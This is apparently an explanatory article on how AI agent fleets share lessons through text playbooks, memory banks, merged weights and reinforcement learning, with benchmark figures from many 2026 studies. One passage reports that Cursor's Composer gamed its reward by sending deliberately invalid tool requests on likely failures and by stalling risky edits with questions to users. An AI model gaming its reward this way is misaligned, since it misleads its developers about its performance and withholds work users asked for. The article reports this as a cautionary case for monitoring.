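A playbook can carry lessons from one job to the next. In the usual method, an agent attempts a task and writes a short reflection on what went right or wrong, and an editing model then updates the playbook. If 100 agents work at the same time, the editing model has to combine 100 reflections at once.

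*Combee* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the editor does worse when it handles many reflections at once. On a set of financial calculations, accuracy was 87.0% when the editor handled one reflection at a time and 72.5% when it handled 100. The number of playbook updates fell from 264 to 21. All the reflections fitted into the editor's context, so lack of space wasn't the cause. The editor kept general reminders and dropped specific advice, such as how to round the result of a particular formula. When it handled one reflection at a time, 19 entries each proved helpful at least three times in later use, compared with none when it handled 100.

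Combee gives the editor fewer reflections to handle at once. It makes two copies of each reflection, shuffles them, and divides them into groups. The number of groups is roughly the square root of the number of reflections, so 100 reflections would give about ten groups. The editor turns each group into a set of updates, then merges those sets into the playbook. Because each reflection appears twice, the editor has a second chance to notice a useful one, and that reflection may appear beside another that helps explain it.

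The system also chooses how many agents to run before each merge. It makes short trial runs and fits a curve, T(*b*) = *A* × *b*^(−α), to the time needed to work through all the training tasks when *b* reflections go into each merge. Each increase in *b* saves less time than the one before. Combee sets *b* at the point where one more reflection would save less than a chosen amount of time τ, given by *b* = (α*A*/τ)^(1/(α+1)).

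On AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, more parallel work at first improved the playbook and then damaged it:

| Reflections per merge | Average score | Training time | Playbook length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 53.3% | none | none |
| 1 | 58.1% | 86 minutes | 1,578 tokens |
| 5 | 63.7% | 30 minutes | 4,697 tokens |
| 10 | 65.4% | 19 minutes | 2,329 tokens |
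| 20 | 58.1% | 10 minutes | 954 tokens |
| 40 | 55.7% | 5 minutes | 526 tokens |
| 40, with Combee | 65.8% | 7 minutes | 6,887 tokens |

Combee matched the best ordinary result while taking a little over a third as long. On command-line tasks it scored 35.6%, against 31.0% for an ordinary merge of the same size and 37.9% for the slow method. The command-line test had only 29 tasks with three attempts each, so Combee's lead over the ordinary merge is four successes in 87 attempts.

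Both the copying and the grouping seem to matter. On the financial calculations, using a single copy of each reflection lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 82.5%. Using four copies lowered it to 82.0%, probably because the repeats crowded out other reflections. Summarising the reflections in stages before giving them to the editor lowered accuracy much further, to 72.5%. An operator pooling many agents' lessons should therefore divide the reading among several calls and keep the original wording for as long as possible.

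### A temporary memory and a lasting bank

*EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) keeps lessons that matter only for the current problem separate from those that will help with many. The system answers questions about images, such as charts, maps and scanned documents, and uses two small models to manage its memories.

While building its store of lessons, the system can attempt a question several times. After each attempt, one of the small models revises a temporary memory, which is used to start the next attempt. The memory contains written advice and can include a relevant part of the image. For a transit map, the advice might be to check where two lines actually cross, with a close-up of the station.

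Accepted lessons then go into a lasting *bank*, which the other small model arranges as a tree. Each lesson is a leaf, and related lessons share a branch. The model can merge branches, split one that has become too broad, or summarise several lessons as a general rule if the rule has enough support. For a new question, the system finds a few likely matches in the tree, and the model selects rules, an example or nothing.

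To test the bank by itself, the researchers froze it, turned off the temporary memory and allowed one attempt per question. They used 11 benchmarks and four combinations of model and harness, each with a bank built from 1,000 separate questions. Average scores were 1.7 to 4.9 points higher than with no memory, but some individual scores fell. In the combination with the largest average gain, the score on one set of document questions fell from 79.5 to 66.1.

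On a test of reading documents, the system scored 57.1 without memory and 67.3 with the tree. It scored 52.2 when the researchers stored lessons from the same questions as a plain list. The lessons were much the same, so whether they helped or hurt depended largely on how the system organised and retrieved them.

Zeng and colleagues also let a second harness use the bank and add lessons from another 1,000 questions. The original harness then scored 2.1 to 3.2 points higher than with its own bank. But the enlarged bank drew on twice as many questions, and they did not test the original harness adding the second thousand itself, so the gain may come from having more lessons rather than lessons from a different system. Some additions also lowered scores. One harness's score on the document-reading test fell from 63.4 to 58.9 after the weaker harness added its lessons.

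### Coding agents with several parents

Agents can also pass on changes to their own software. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, had coding agents rewrite their own harnesses, the tools and instructions around the model. Each new agent came from a single parent, so a useful tool in one line of descent never reached the others. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) let new agents draw on two parents. Both systems change only the harness and leave the model's weights the same.

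The system favours parents that perform well and differ from the rest. It scores each agent by multiplying its success rate by the square root of its *novelty*, which measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from those of the four agents most similar to it. An agent with a success rate of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.36 scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so it ranks above an agent with a success rate of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.16, which scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

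Both parents contribute their past code changes and a record of a failed attempt at a task. A model reads all of this and suggests improvements for each parent, such as a better editing tool. Each parent then produces a modified version of itself, and the system keeps each new version that runs and can do basic coding. Over many rounds, an agent can collect tools from a large number of ancestors.

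With the same number of agents, the group method reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while the single-parent method reached 56.7%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the group method scored 88.3% and the single-parent method 68.3%. Weng and colleagues identified nine tools that had driven most of the improvement. The best agent from the group method had eight of them, while the best single-parent agent had five, although other branches had discovered the four it lacked. This resembles the earlier example of a task that needs five discoveries, where an isolated agent must make all five itself.

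Sharing may not explain the whole difference, since the two methods also choose parents differently. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $13,000, so checking how much the results vary is expensive. In a smaller test, agents repaired a deliberate fault in their own code in 1.4 rounds on average when they could learn from a partner's records, and in 5 when they couldn't. That is unsurprising, because the partner didn't have the fault.

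All of these tasks have tests that show whether an answer is right. Weng and co-author Xin Eric Wang told VentureBeat that sharing is riskier in areas such as creative writing, where success is harder to score. There, agents may pass on "low-quality experiences that act as noise", so the system would need stronger filters. But a filter needs a way to recognise good experiences, and these areas lack a reliable one. Fioresi and colleagues could train their controller because their practice questions had known answers. When an untrained model did the same job on GAIA, the results were worse than with no sharing. For work without a reliable verifier, it may be safer to share less or to have people approve what agents share.

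### How far knowledge written by one model helps another

A fleet may include several models, and an operator who switches to a new one will want to keep the old one's lessons. Kim and colleagues found that memories from another model usually help a little less than a model's own. On three sets of coding tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 51.5% of the tasks with no memory, 51.8% with memories from DeepSeek V3.2, 52.8% with memories from Qwen3-Coder and 54.3% with its own. But Qwen3-Coder gained as much from GPT-5-mini's memories as from its own.

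EpiCon's results are similar. In one harness, Gemma4-31B gained an average of 3.2 points from a bank that a Qwen model had built, roughly three quarters of the 4.2 or so points it gained from its own bank. The Qwen model's bank also helped the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna on all four benchmarks tested, raising its mathematics score from 51.2 to 57.2.

Combining lessons from several models may work better still. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills based on the work of several models gave 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on any one model. One model's mistakes or habits are less likely to become general rules when the other models don't share them. But skills for one professional role lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points when agents used them in another.

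How much a shared memory helps can depend more on the task than on the model. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), several models received an unchanged copy of a memory that a mid-sized model had developed. Claude Opus 5 gained 15.6 points on simulated customer service for a shop but only one point on the same kind of work for an airline, where it already scored close to 90%.

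Some reports make skill transfer between models look better than the evidence supports. In *SkillAdam* (2026), the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored about 81% as high as GPT-5.5 when both used skills developed with GPT-5.5. That figure includes whatever the smaller model could already do without the skills. A better measure of transfer is how much a model's score improves when it uses the borrowed skills.

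By that standard, shared knowledge sometimes hurts performance. *XferAgent* (2026) used GAIA questions to test several ways of sharing experience between agents. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 48.2% without any memory and 52.2% with the paper's own method, but below 48.2% with every rival memory system. Much of a general lesson is redundant for a strong model, and a poor lesson can still distract it.

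## Sharing knowledge through model weights

To use a lesson from a shared board, an agent has to find it, make room for it in its context and decide to follow it. A developer can avoid these steps by training the lesson into the model's weights, so every instance started afterwards already has it. But changing the weights takes hours or longer and can affect everything else the model does.

### Averaging what many instances learned

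In *reinforcement learning*, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, each of which gets a score called a *reward*. Many instances with the same weights can make attempts at once. For each attempt, the training software calculates a *gradient*, a list with one number per weight. Each number shows which way to change that weight, and how strongly, to make a good attempt likelier or a bad one less likely. The software then averages the gradients and updates the weights:

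θ_new = θ + η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here θ is the current weights, g₁ to gₙ are the gradients from *n* instances, and η is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the step. Every instance then loads the new weights.

Suppose a model has only one weight, *w*, and uses it to choose between two ways of repairing a program. It picks repair A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)) and repair B the rest of the time, so each has a 50% chance when *w* is 0. One instance tries A and succeeds, for a reward of 1. Another tries B and fails, for a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the first instance's reward was 0.5 above average and the second's was 0.5 below.

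At *w* = 0, raising *w* changes A's log probability at a rate of 0.5 and B's at a rate of −0.5. Multiplying each rate by how much better or worse the attempt did gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the first instance, which succeeded, and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 for the second, which failed. The two instances contribute equally to the average gradient, which is also 0.25. With a learning rate of 1, *w* rises to 0.25, and every later copy picks A about 56% of the time.

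Suppose the second instance had a different job, where B was the right repair and scored 0.5 above average. Its gradient would be −0.25, the two gradients would average to zero, and the model would learn nothing from either attempt. A real model has billions of weights, so it can usually learn to use A for one job and B for another. Lessons from different jobs still interfere somewhat.

Because the software averages the gradients, extra instances make each step more reliable but no larger. If the attempts are independent, the random error in the average shrinks with the square root of their number, so 100 instances reduce it to a tenth. The developer can then take bigger steps more safely, but 100 times the experience won't generally make the model learn 100 times as fast. Extra instances help most when they encounter situations that the others haven't.

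### A coding model trained on its users' work

Developers usually train coding models on simulated tasks before release. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, also trains its Composer model on what happens when customers use it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, and checks that the new version hasn't got worse on standard tests before releasing it.

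When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the training increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%. The gains are modest, but everyone who uses the new version gets them.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid tool request, so the model began sending invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. Agents that share weights all pick up bad habits along with useful skills, so a fleet that learns this way needs constant monitoring.

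### Merging copies that trained apart

Sending all the experience to one place can be impractical, especially for robots with cameras. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging*, put the traffic at terabytes a day for raw data and megabytes a day for trained weights. In their approach, each robot trains its own *policy*, the network that turns what it senses into movements, and sends only the weights. The simplest way to combine *N* policies is to average them:

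θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N) / N

The robots can then load the merged policy, train further on their own data and merge again. Repeating this cycle is called *federated averaging*, or FedAvg.

Plain averaging can fail even when all the robots have learned exactly the same skill, because two networks can store it in different places. Imagine a robot that turns towards the brighter of two lights by subtracting the reading on its right from the reading on its left. Its network has two neurons, one for each sensor, and it makes no difference which neuron does which job:

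| Network | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Turn to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | Reads left, multiplied by 1 | Reads right, multiplied by −1 | Left − right |
| Robot B | Reads right, multiplied by −1 | Reads left, multiplied by 1 | Left − right |
| Average | Reads half of each, multiplied by 0 | Reads half of each, multiplied by 0 | Always 0 |

Both robots work perfectly, but the merged robot never turns. Swapping Robot B's neurons before averaging would fix it.

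Wang and colleagues' method, Fleet-merge, looks for such swaps in much larger networks. It averages the robots' policies to get a reference, then searches for an ordering of each robot's neurons that fits the reference better. To test an ordering, it blends the reordered policy with the reference and checks how well the blend imitates examples from that robot's data, which never leave the robot. During the search, a neuron can be partly in one position and partly in another, which lets the software improve the ordering in small steps. The software then rounds the result to a true reordering, recalculates the average and repeats the process.

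The researchers tested fleet-merge in simulation, on tasks with a wrench, a hammer, a spatula and a knife, and on Meta-World, a set of 50 manipulation tasks. They report that it beat the alternatives by more than 50%. On the tool tasks, its merged policy was also a better starting point for further training than one made by plain averaging. With repeated merging, a single policy learned to do nearly all the Meta-World tasks. Performance declined gradually as merges became less frequent, and it never exceeded that of a single policy trained on all the data.

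Since then, many robot developers have switched to *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Copies fine-tuned from the same model start with their neurons in the same order, so reordering is probably less important for them. Merging can also help a robot keep its general abilities after further training. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) does this by blending the newly trained policy with the original, and finds that merging only the language part of the network is often enough.

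Copies with a common origin can still be hard to merge. *Train Together or Merge Later?* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in specialists for 18 simulated kitchen tasks. Training had changed the layers that translate between each specialist's internal numbers and the robot arm's movements, and the rest of the network had adjusted to compensate. Averaging the specialists' weights disrupted that adjustment. Keeping the translating layers fixed during training raised the average success rate of four merging methods from 17.0% to 52.8%.

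The paper's own method, PolicyWeave, looks at the scene and the instruction before each task and merges only the specialists that seem relevant. After practising with reinforcement learning, the specialists scored 76.2% on their own tasks. PolicyWeave scored 74.1%, and a single policy trained on all the tasks together scored 60.7% with about the same amount of practice. But PolicyWeave sometimes selects just one specialist and uses it unchanged, so part of its success comes from picking the right specialist. The best method that used one fixed set of weights for every task reached 62.8%, only two points above joint training.

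### Different models that train on each other's attempts

Averaging weights requires networks of the same shape, but models of different shapes can exchange their attempts at problems instead. In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two or three models answer the same mathematics questions, then trained each model on all of the marked answers. After training, each model worked alone. Their method, HACPO, makes four adjustments for the differences between the models.

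Two of them adjust for differences in ability between the models. Suppose one model gets 60% of answers right and the other 30%. Their combined average, 45%, is too high a standard for the weaker model and too low for the stronger one, so HACPO gives each model its own. It halves the stronger model's scores when averaging for the weaker model, and doubles the weaker model's scores when averaging for the stronger one. This produces standards of about 30% for the weaker model and 60% for the stronger. HACPO also gives the stronger model's answers twice the usual influence on the weaker model, and the weaker model's answers half the usual influence on the stronger.

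The other two adjustments deal with differences in style between models. Training becomes unstable if a model learns too much from text it would rarely write itself, so HACPO reduces the influence of such answers. It also limits how much borrowed answers can change the model, and tightens that limit with each update made from the same batch. Training became severely unstable without any limit.

The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests. "Best training alone" is the highest score from three ways of training the model without a partner, one of which used twice as many of the model's own attempts.

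| Model and its partner | Before training | Best training alone | Plain sharing | HACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with its Instruct version | 63.5% | 71.7% | 58.3% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with Qwen3-4B | 78.9% | 79.9% | 69.1% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.8% | 46.7% | 42.5% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 41.2% | 57.9% | 52.6% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, with Llama3.2-3B | 41.2% | 57.9% | 52.6% | 59.7% |
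| Llama3.2-3B, with Qwen3-4B-Base | 28.9% | 35.1% | 29.4% | 39.0% |

Plain sharing was worse than training alone in every case, and it left the first two models worse than they were before training. HACPO always beat training alone. Its reported average advantage is 3.6 points over models that trained alone on twice as many of their own attempts. Its advantage over the best result from training alone is 2.7 points.

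Stronger models also gained from weaker partners. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher success rate than its 4-billion-parameter partner on 627 of 7,424 problems, so the larger model could still learn from it. When three small models from different companies trained together, each scored 1.6 to 1.9 points higher than when it trained alone with three times as many attempts. These experiments all used small models and questions with checkable answers, so it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to large models or to work that is harder to mark.

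### Robot fleets

Robots are a good test of shared weights because each one has its own body, camera angles and wear. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 two-armed robots practised five tabletop tasks, such as folding a T-shirt or packing a phone and its accessories into a box. People first trained a policy for each task with demonstrations and corrections. The robots then improved each policy from their own attempts, while operators reset the table and marked each attempt as a success or failure.

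The system trains the policy to imitate successful attempts and uses failures to decide which parts of those attempts to train on most. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of the robot's camera images and arm positions from shortly before the attempt ended. It searches the whole fleet's successes for the ten closest matches. It then extends each match by about a second on both sides and trains on those segments more often, so one robot's failure can lead the fleet to learn more from another robot's success.

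The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data. Average success across the five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. On phone packing, the starting policy succeeded in 95 of 120 trials, the policy from a fleet of 16 robots in 104, and the one from 96 robots in 118. People operating the robots remotely succeeded 75% of the time. Some part of the 96-robot fleet broke down every 22 minutes on average, but the others kept working and faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time.

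Small fleets did worse. With eight robots, success on phone packing and stool assembly fell below the starting policy's, perhaps because the robots hadn't collected enough varied successes to match their failures. In the earlier stage, where people corrected the robots, training with a single robot also lowered success on some of the harder tasks. The policy may have adapted too closely to that robot and its operator.

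Every robot practised for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also collected more data. The experiment therefore shows that pooled experience becomes more useful as it grows, but not whether 96 robots learn more than one robot would from the same total hours. The fleet probably has an advantage because its experience is more varied, and it certainly finishes sooner.

A second experiment, *Learning while Deploying* (2026), trained one policy for eight tasks, including restocking groceries, on 16 two-armed robots. The policy reached an average success rate of 95%, with the largest gains on tasks lasting three to five minutes. It learned from human interventions as well as the robots' own attempts.

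Wang and colleagues summed up their goal in 2023 as "One robot learns, the entire fleet learns". A company can truthfully announce something similar as soon as it can send a new policy to all its robots, before anyone knows whether the skill works on the others. Finding that out requires success rates from before and after the update on robots that didn't supply the data. The two 2026 experiments measured success on a limited set of tasks, with people nearby, so they don't show how well a commercial fleet would learn in thousands of different homes or factories.

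### Personal copies that merge regularly

Some developers want each customer's copy of a model to keep learning as it works. Pathways AI's *Coasean Economics of Agent Swarms* describes a hypothetical AI worker that joins an organisation, learns every day and has its weights updated at night. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, a start-up called Engram plans to train a model on a team's knowledge so that it has as much knowledge of the company as someone who has worked there for several years.

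A developer could combine such copies every week. Each copy would learn from its own team on weekdays, and at the weekend the developer would merge the changes and send the result to every team. This would apply federated averaging to offices instead of robots. The kitchen experiments suggest that it would work better if all the copies kept some layers fixed and each team received only the changes relevant to its work. Nobody has yet shown that the whole cycle works with large language models in ordinary offices.

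Keeping the copies separate may also make more sense. O'Neill and Partridge (2026) argue in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that continual learning costs more the more general a model is, which favours many specialised models over one general model. They work for Baseten, which sells services for running AI models. If they are right, an accountant's copy would mostly learn from other accountants' copies, and much of the fleet would never merge.

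### Forgetting, feedback, privacy and delay

A network that learns something new tends to overwrite what it knew before, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, so an update could erase that too. In a fleet with shared weights, every copy would lose it at the same time. Testing each version before release, as Cursor does, catches only the losses the tests cover. Blending the new weights with the old ones can reduce forgetting but may also weaken the new skill.

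Feedback is also often sparse. An agent may take hundreds of actions and get one verdict at the end, with no indication of which action mattered. Jackson and colleagues say Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect future agents to work for several hours between reactions. Each verdict should then be more informative, because the user will be judging a finished result. The robot fleet handles a single yes or no by concentrating on the moments before a failure. This would work less well for a coding agent that made the mistake three hours before the failure.

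Learning from customers can also compromise their privacy. Merging lets a company send weights instead of documents, but a model can memorise passages from its training data and might repeat one firm's secrets to another. The start-up Trajectory, which presented its work in Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, is working on ways to learn from interactions without training on customer data. Stricter protections of this kind reduce the number of specific facts that one customer's copy can pass to another's.

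Even a fast weight update takes hours. Cursor's five-hour cycle is quick by industry standards. For its simpler autocomplete model, Cursor reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step. In the earlier invented example, 100 agents with a shared board made all five discoveries in five hours, so a single update would have arrived as they finished. A fleet that needs a discovery the same day has to share it as text. Weights are better suited to skills that are hard to put into words and will still be useful next week.

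### What deployed frontier models do

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says it makes sense for now to deploy frontier models with fixed weights. Otherwise, malicious users could teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Lawfare also says that continual learning isn't yet part of frontier models. Fixed weights still seem to have been normal in late 2026. Pathways AI, writing after the July incident at OpenAI, described nightly weight updates as a vision for the future.

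Composer is a partial exception. Its weights change with use, but only when Cursor releases a new version. Composer is also close to the frontier. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at coding.

In most other products, any learning between releases happens outside the weights, in memories and instructions, and there is often little of it. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* observes that a deployed system is often no better on day 500 than on day one. Claims that an agent "learns continually" can mislead, because many refer only to stored text. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning* notes that the first version of Continual Learning Bench, a benchmark for this ability, tested conversation histories, retrieved memories and notepads,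 but no method that updates weights.

*Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that methods for updating a model's weights with what it learns from experience may be closer to working at scale than most people assume.

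## How fleet-level learning differs from improving one agent

An agent instance can pass a lesson to others through text or through weight updates. But a fleet's results can also improve without any sharing, such as through a better model or a lucky attempt, so a useful definition of fleet-level learning has to exclude those cases.

*Fleet-level learning* happens when the experience of some instances improves the performance of others that never had it, and the improvement outlasts the instance that made the discovery. An experimenter can test for this by starting fresh instances, giving half of them access to what earlier instances stored, and comparing the two groups' scores. If the group with access does no better, the stored information has not produced fleet-level learning.

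### A better model, a longer run and a lucky attempt

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* is a good reference for what agents achieve alone. The AI company did 153 runs across 18 models. Each agent had eight GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and no internet access. The agent had to improve the training method so that a small language model reached a set standard in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

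After a day, Claude Fable 5 had got down to 3,010 steps and GPT-5.5 to 3,234, a difference of 224 steps between the two models and their harnesses. Letting Claude Fable 5 continue to just under nine days cut another 284 steps, bringing it to 2,726 and closing 82% of the gap to the human record. Luck also mattered, since two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day.

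None of these gains is fleet-level learning. A better model's advantage comes from the developer's training, and every instance has it from the start. In a longer run, one agent builds on its own results. Taking the best of many attempts selects one result, but the other instances learn nothing from it. Prime Intellect did some of this selection itself, usually starting at least three runs per model and continuing only the most promising.

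An agent can still learn during a longer run. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks. One continuous run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts scored 36.1. In the continuous run, the agent was clearly using its earlier work, but no other instance benefited.

### Where the gain is and who gets it

| Source of the gain | Location | Who gets it | What remains after the run | How to undo it |
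|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better base model | Weights | Every instance of the new model | All of it | Return to the old model |
| Longer run by one agent | That agent's context and files | That agent | The files | Restore earlier files |
| Best of many attempts | The winning answer | Whoever receives the answer | One answer | Discard it |
| Fleet-level learning through text | Shared board or library | Every instance that reads it | Whatever the instances posted | Delete the post |
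| Fleet-level learning through weights | Updated weights | Every instance started afterwards | All of it | Return to the old weights and lose other recent lessons |

Text can spread between agents in minutes, whereas a weight update takes hours. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied teams whose members shared a forum. In one run, six of eight teammates submitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Habits also spread. On one task, after an agent began announcing its experiments before running them, 88% of its teammates did the same.

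A bad post is easy to delete, but other instances may have already acted on it. Reports of failure are especially risky. In Prime Intellect's runs, Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. If it had reported on a shared board that the technique didn't work, it could have discouraged every other agent from trying it. The best runs retested old failures whenever the recipe changed, and one late retest by Fable saved 31 steps. A post about a failure should include the exact recipe, so that other agents know when to retest it.

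### Harder tasks, or just more copies of the best answer

Teammates that resubmit the best solution only catch up with the leader. To solve a harder task, one of them has to improve on the solution it copied.

Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) saw both happen in *CORAL*. Four Claude Opus 4.6 agents with a shared memory tried to make a program run in fewer processor cycles. They started 36% of their attempts from another agent's code, and two thirds of new records came from those attempts. All four agents reached 1,103 cycles, while one agent working alone reached 1,350 and the previous record was 1,363. But the four made 596 attempts and the single agent made 56, so sharing can't explain all of the improvement. The paper's claim that a single agent falls short even with four times the compute is based on the best of four isolated agents, not on one agent running four times as long.

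In Wang and colleagues' tests, pooling knowledge helped most on a mathematics project where agents had to complete missing proofs. With the small model Qwen3.8-27B, the best of 100 isolated agents completed 19.0% of the proofs, while the best of ten teams of ten agents completed 54.8%. With the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, though, isolated agents did about one percentage point better than teams.

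Pooling also helped little where nearly every attempt failed. On one such programming task, a team of ten Qwen agents averaged 1.33, while the best of ten isolated agents scored 1.77. Pooling seems to help most when a task is too hard for one instance to finish but easy enough for each instance to find something worth sharing.

Pooling also raised both the best score and the general level of scores in Weng and colleagues' work on coding agents with several parents. The worst of their top five agents scored 58.3%, higher than the 56.7% scored by the best agent from the method without sharing.

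### One agent with the same total experience

A fleet usually accumulates more experience than a single agent, simply because it has more instances. A few experiments remove that advantage.

Wang and colleagues compared three ways to use 12 hours of agent time on a machine-learning task. One agent working for 12 hours scored 52.7 on average. Two agents working for six hours each scored 57.4 when they shared a forum, and the better of two isolated agents scored 57.6. The gain over one agent therefore came from having a second attempt rather than from pooling. This is a small test on one task, and the researchers took the six-hour scores from runs planned for 12 hours.

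For long runs, alternating between one agent and several may work best. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) found that agents tend to settle on an approach early and spend days refining it. Their method starts four agents and lets the one with the best score continue alone. After a third of the budget, and again after two thirds, four new agents start from its files but without its conversation, and the best of them continues.

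With equal budgets on 13 tasks, a single run scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best of four isolated runs scored 0.54, and fork-and-flush scored 0.78. The researchers also tested each half of the method by itself on 11 of the tasks. Clearing the conversation without adding agents raised the score from 0.45 to 0.55, so some of the gain comes from clearing the conversation. The four agents never see each other's work, and three are discarded each time, so the method passes on what the leader built but doesn't pool what all four learned.

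In coding, extra agents often aren't worth their cost. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested agents on building whole programs. Letting agents use subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better.

Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but there were cheaper ways to get much of the same gain. When rebuilding a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. With one added sentence instructing it to study the original program's behaviour first, the single agent passed 75%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added only two percentage points. But when the researchers made agents keep working for up to 20 hours of agent time on three hard tasks, those with subagents overtook the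 single agent late in the run at equal cost, unless their code broke.

These results give little reason to think that a small group of agents pooling what they learn generally beats one agent with the same total experience. The question remains open for large fleets, because nobody has compared a hundred pooled agents working for a day with one agent working for a hundred days.

### Notes, libraries and a change of model

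When an agent leaves notes and a single successor uses them to continue the same job, that is still one agent given more time. It can be fleet-level learning if ten new instances start from the notes, or if an instance uses them on a different job.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) includes examples of both. In this earlier experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the same kind of training problem with internet access. Each kept a log so that a fresh instance could take over, but this only extended that agent's own run. Partway through, each also wrote down its best ideas for the other. GPT-5.5's result then improved from 3,296 steps to 3,205, but the model had also kept working, and its new recipe didn't use Claude's main techniques.

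In the next round, each agent started with both sets of results, and they reached almost identical scores, 3,037 and 3,040. Both recipes used a technique that had previously appeared only in Claude's best recipe. This might be fleet-level learning, but the technique was already public, so GPT-5.5 could have adopted it without seeing Claude's results.

Agents with frozen weights and a growing library can also learn as a fleet, because the definition depends on what the fleet can do, not where it keeps the knowledge. *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) separates methods that store experience outside a fixed model from those that also train the model. Either kind can count as fleet learning if the stored experience helps other instances. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents that could draw on other users' experience completed more steps correctly on websites than agents limited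 to their own. This held for both models tested.

If an operator replaces the model in the middle of a task, as OpenAI once did, the new model and the old lessons both affect the score. Separating their effects requires testing each model with and without the shared board. Suppose the old model solves 40% of problems without the board and 50% with it, while the new model solves 60% without it and 63% with it. The lessons add ten points to the old model's score but only three to the new one's, so they have lost most of their value even though every post was kept. Lessons about tools may hold up better when the model changes. Weng and colleagues' best harness improved the results of every GPT and Claude model they tried, because its changes concerned tools and ways of working, not prompts suited to one model.

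### One agent with sixteen GPUs

In 2026 SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs across cloud services, gave a single Claude Code agent 16 GPUs to work on *autoresearch*, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In each experiment, the agent edited the training program for a small language model, trained the model for five minutes, and kept the change if the model got better at predicting unseen text. In eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments, about 700 of which gave valid results, and cut the prediction error from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte.

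Having more GPUs also changed how the agent searched. It could test six model widths at once and see the trend, whereas an agent with one GPU might have tried one width, seen no improvement and moved on. It noticed that three of its GPUs were faster, which made any change tested on them look better. From then on, it screened ideas on the slower GPUs and confirmed the best on the faster ones.

SkyPilot says this was nine times as fast as using one GPU, but it only simulated the slower run. The simulated run took 72 hours at about ten experiments an hour, or about 720 experiments, which is roughly the number of valid experiments in the real run. An agent that saw each result before choosing its next experiment might have needed fewer experiments or got stuck.

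One instance planned every experiment and read every result, so this wasn't fleet-level learning. The extra GPUs helped because testing was the slow part. By SkyPilot's figures, the agent spent about a minute on each five-minute experiment. If it had planned them one at a time, it could have kept only about five GPUs busy. It kept more busy by planning 10 to 13 experiments at once.

Extra agents should help more when thinking takes longer than testing, or when one agent runs out of ideas. The agent here showed signs of running out of ideas. Its last 200 or so experiments each gained less than 0.0001, and SkyPilot concluded that further progress would need new ideas about the model's design or longer training. Someone could test whether more agents would have helped by comparing one agent that has all 16 GPUs with four agents that share a board and have four GPUs each.

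### Skills that are hard to write down

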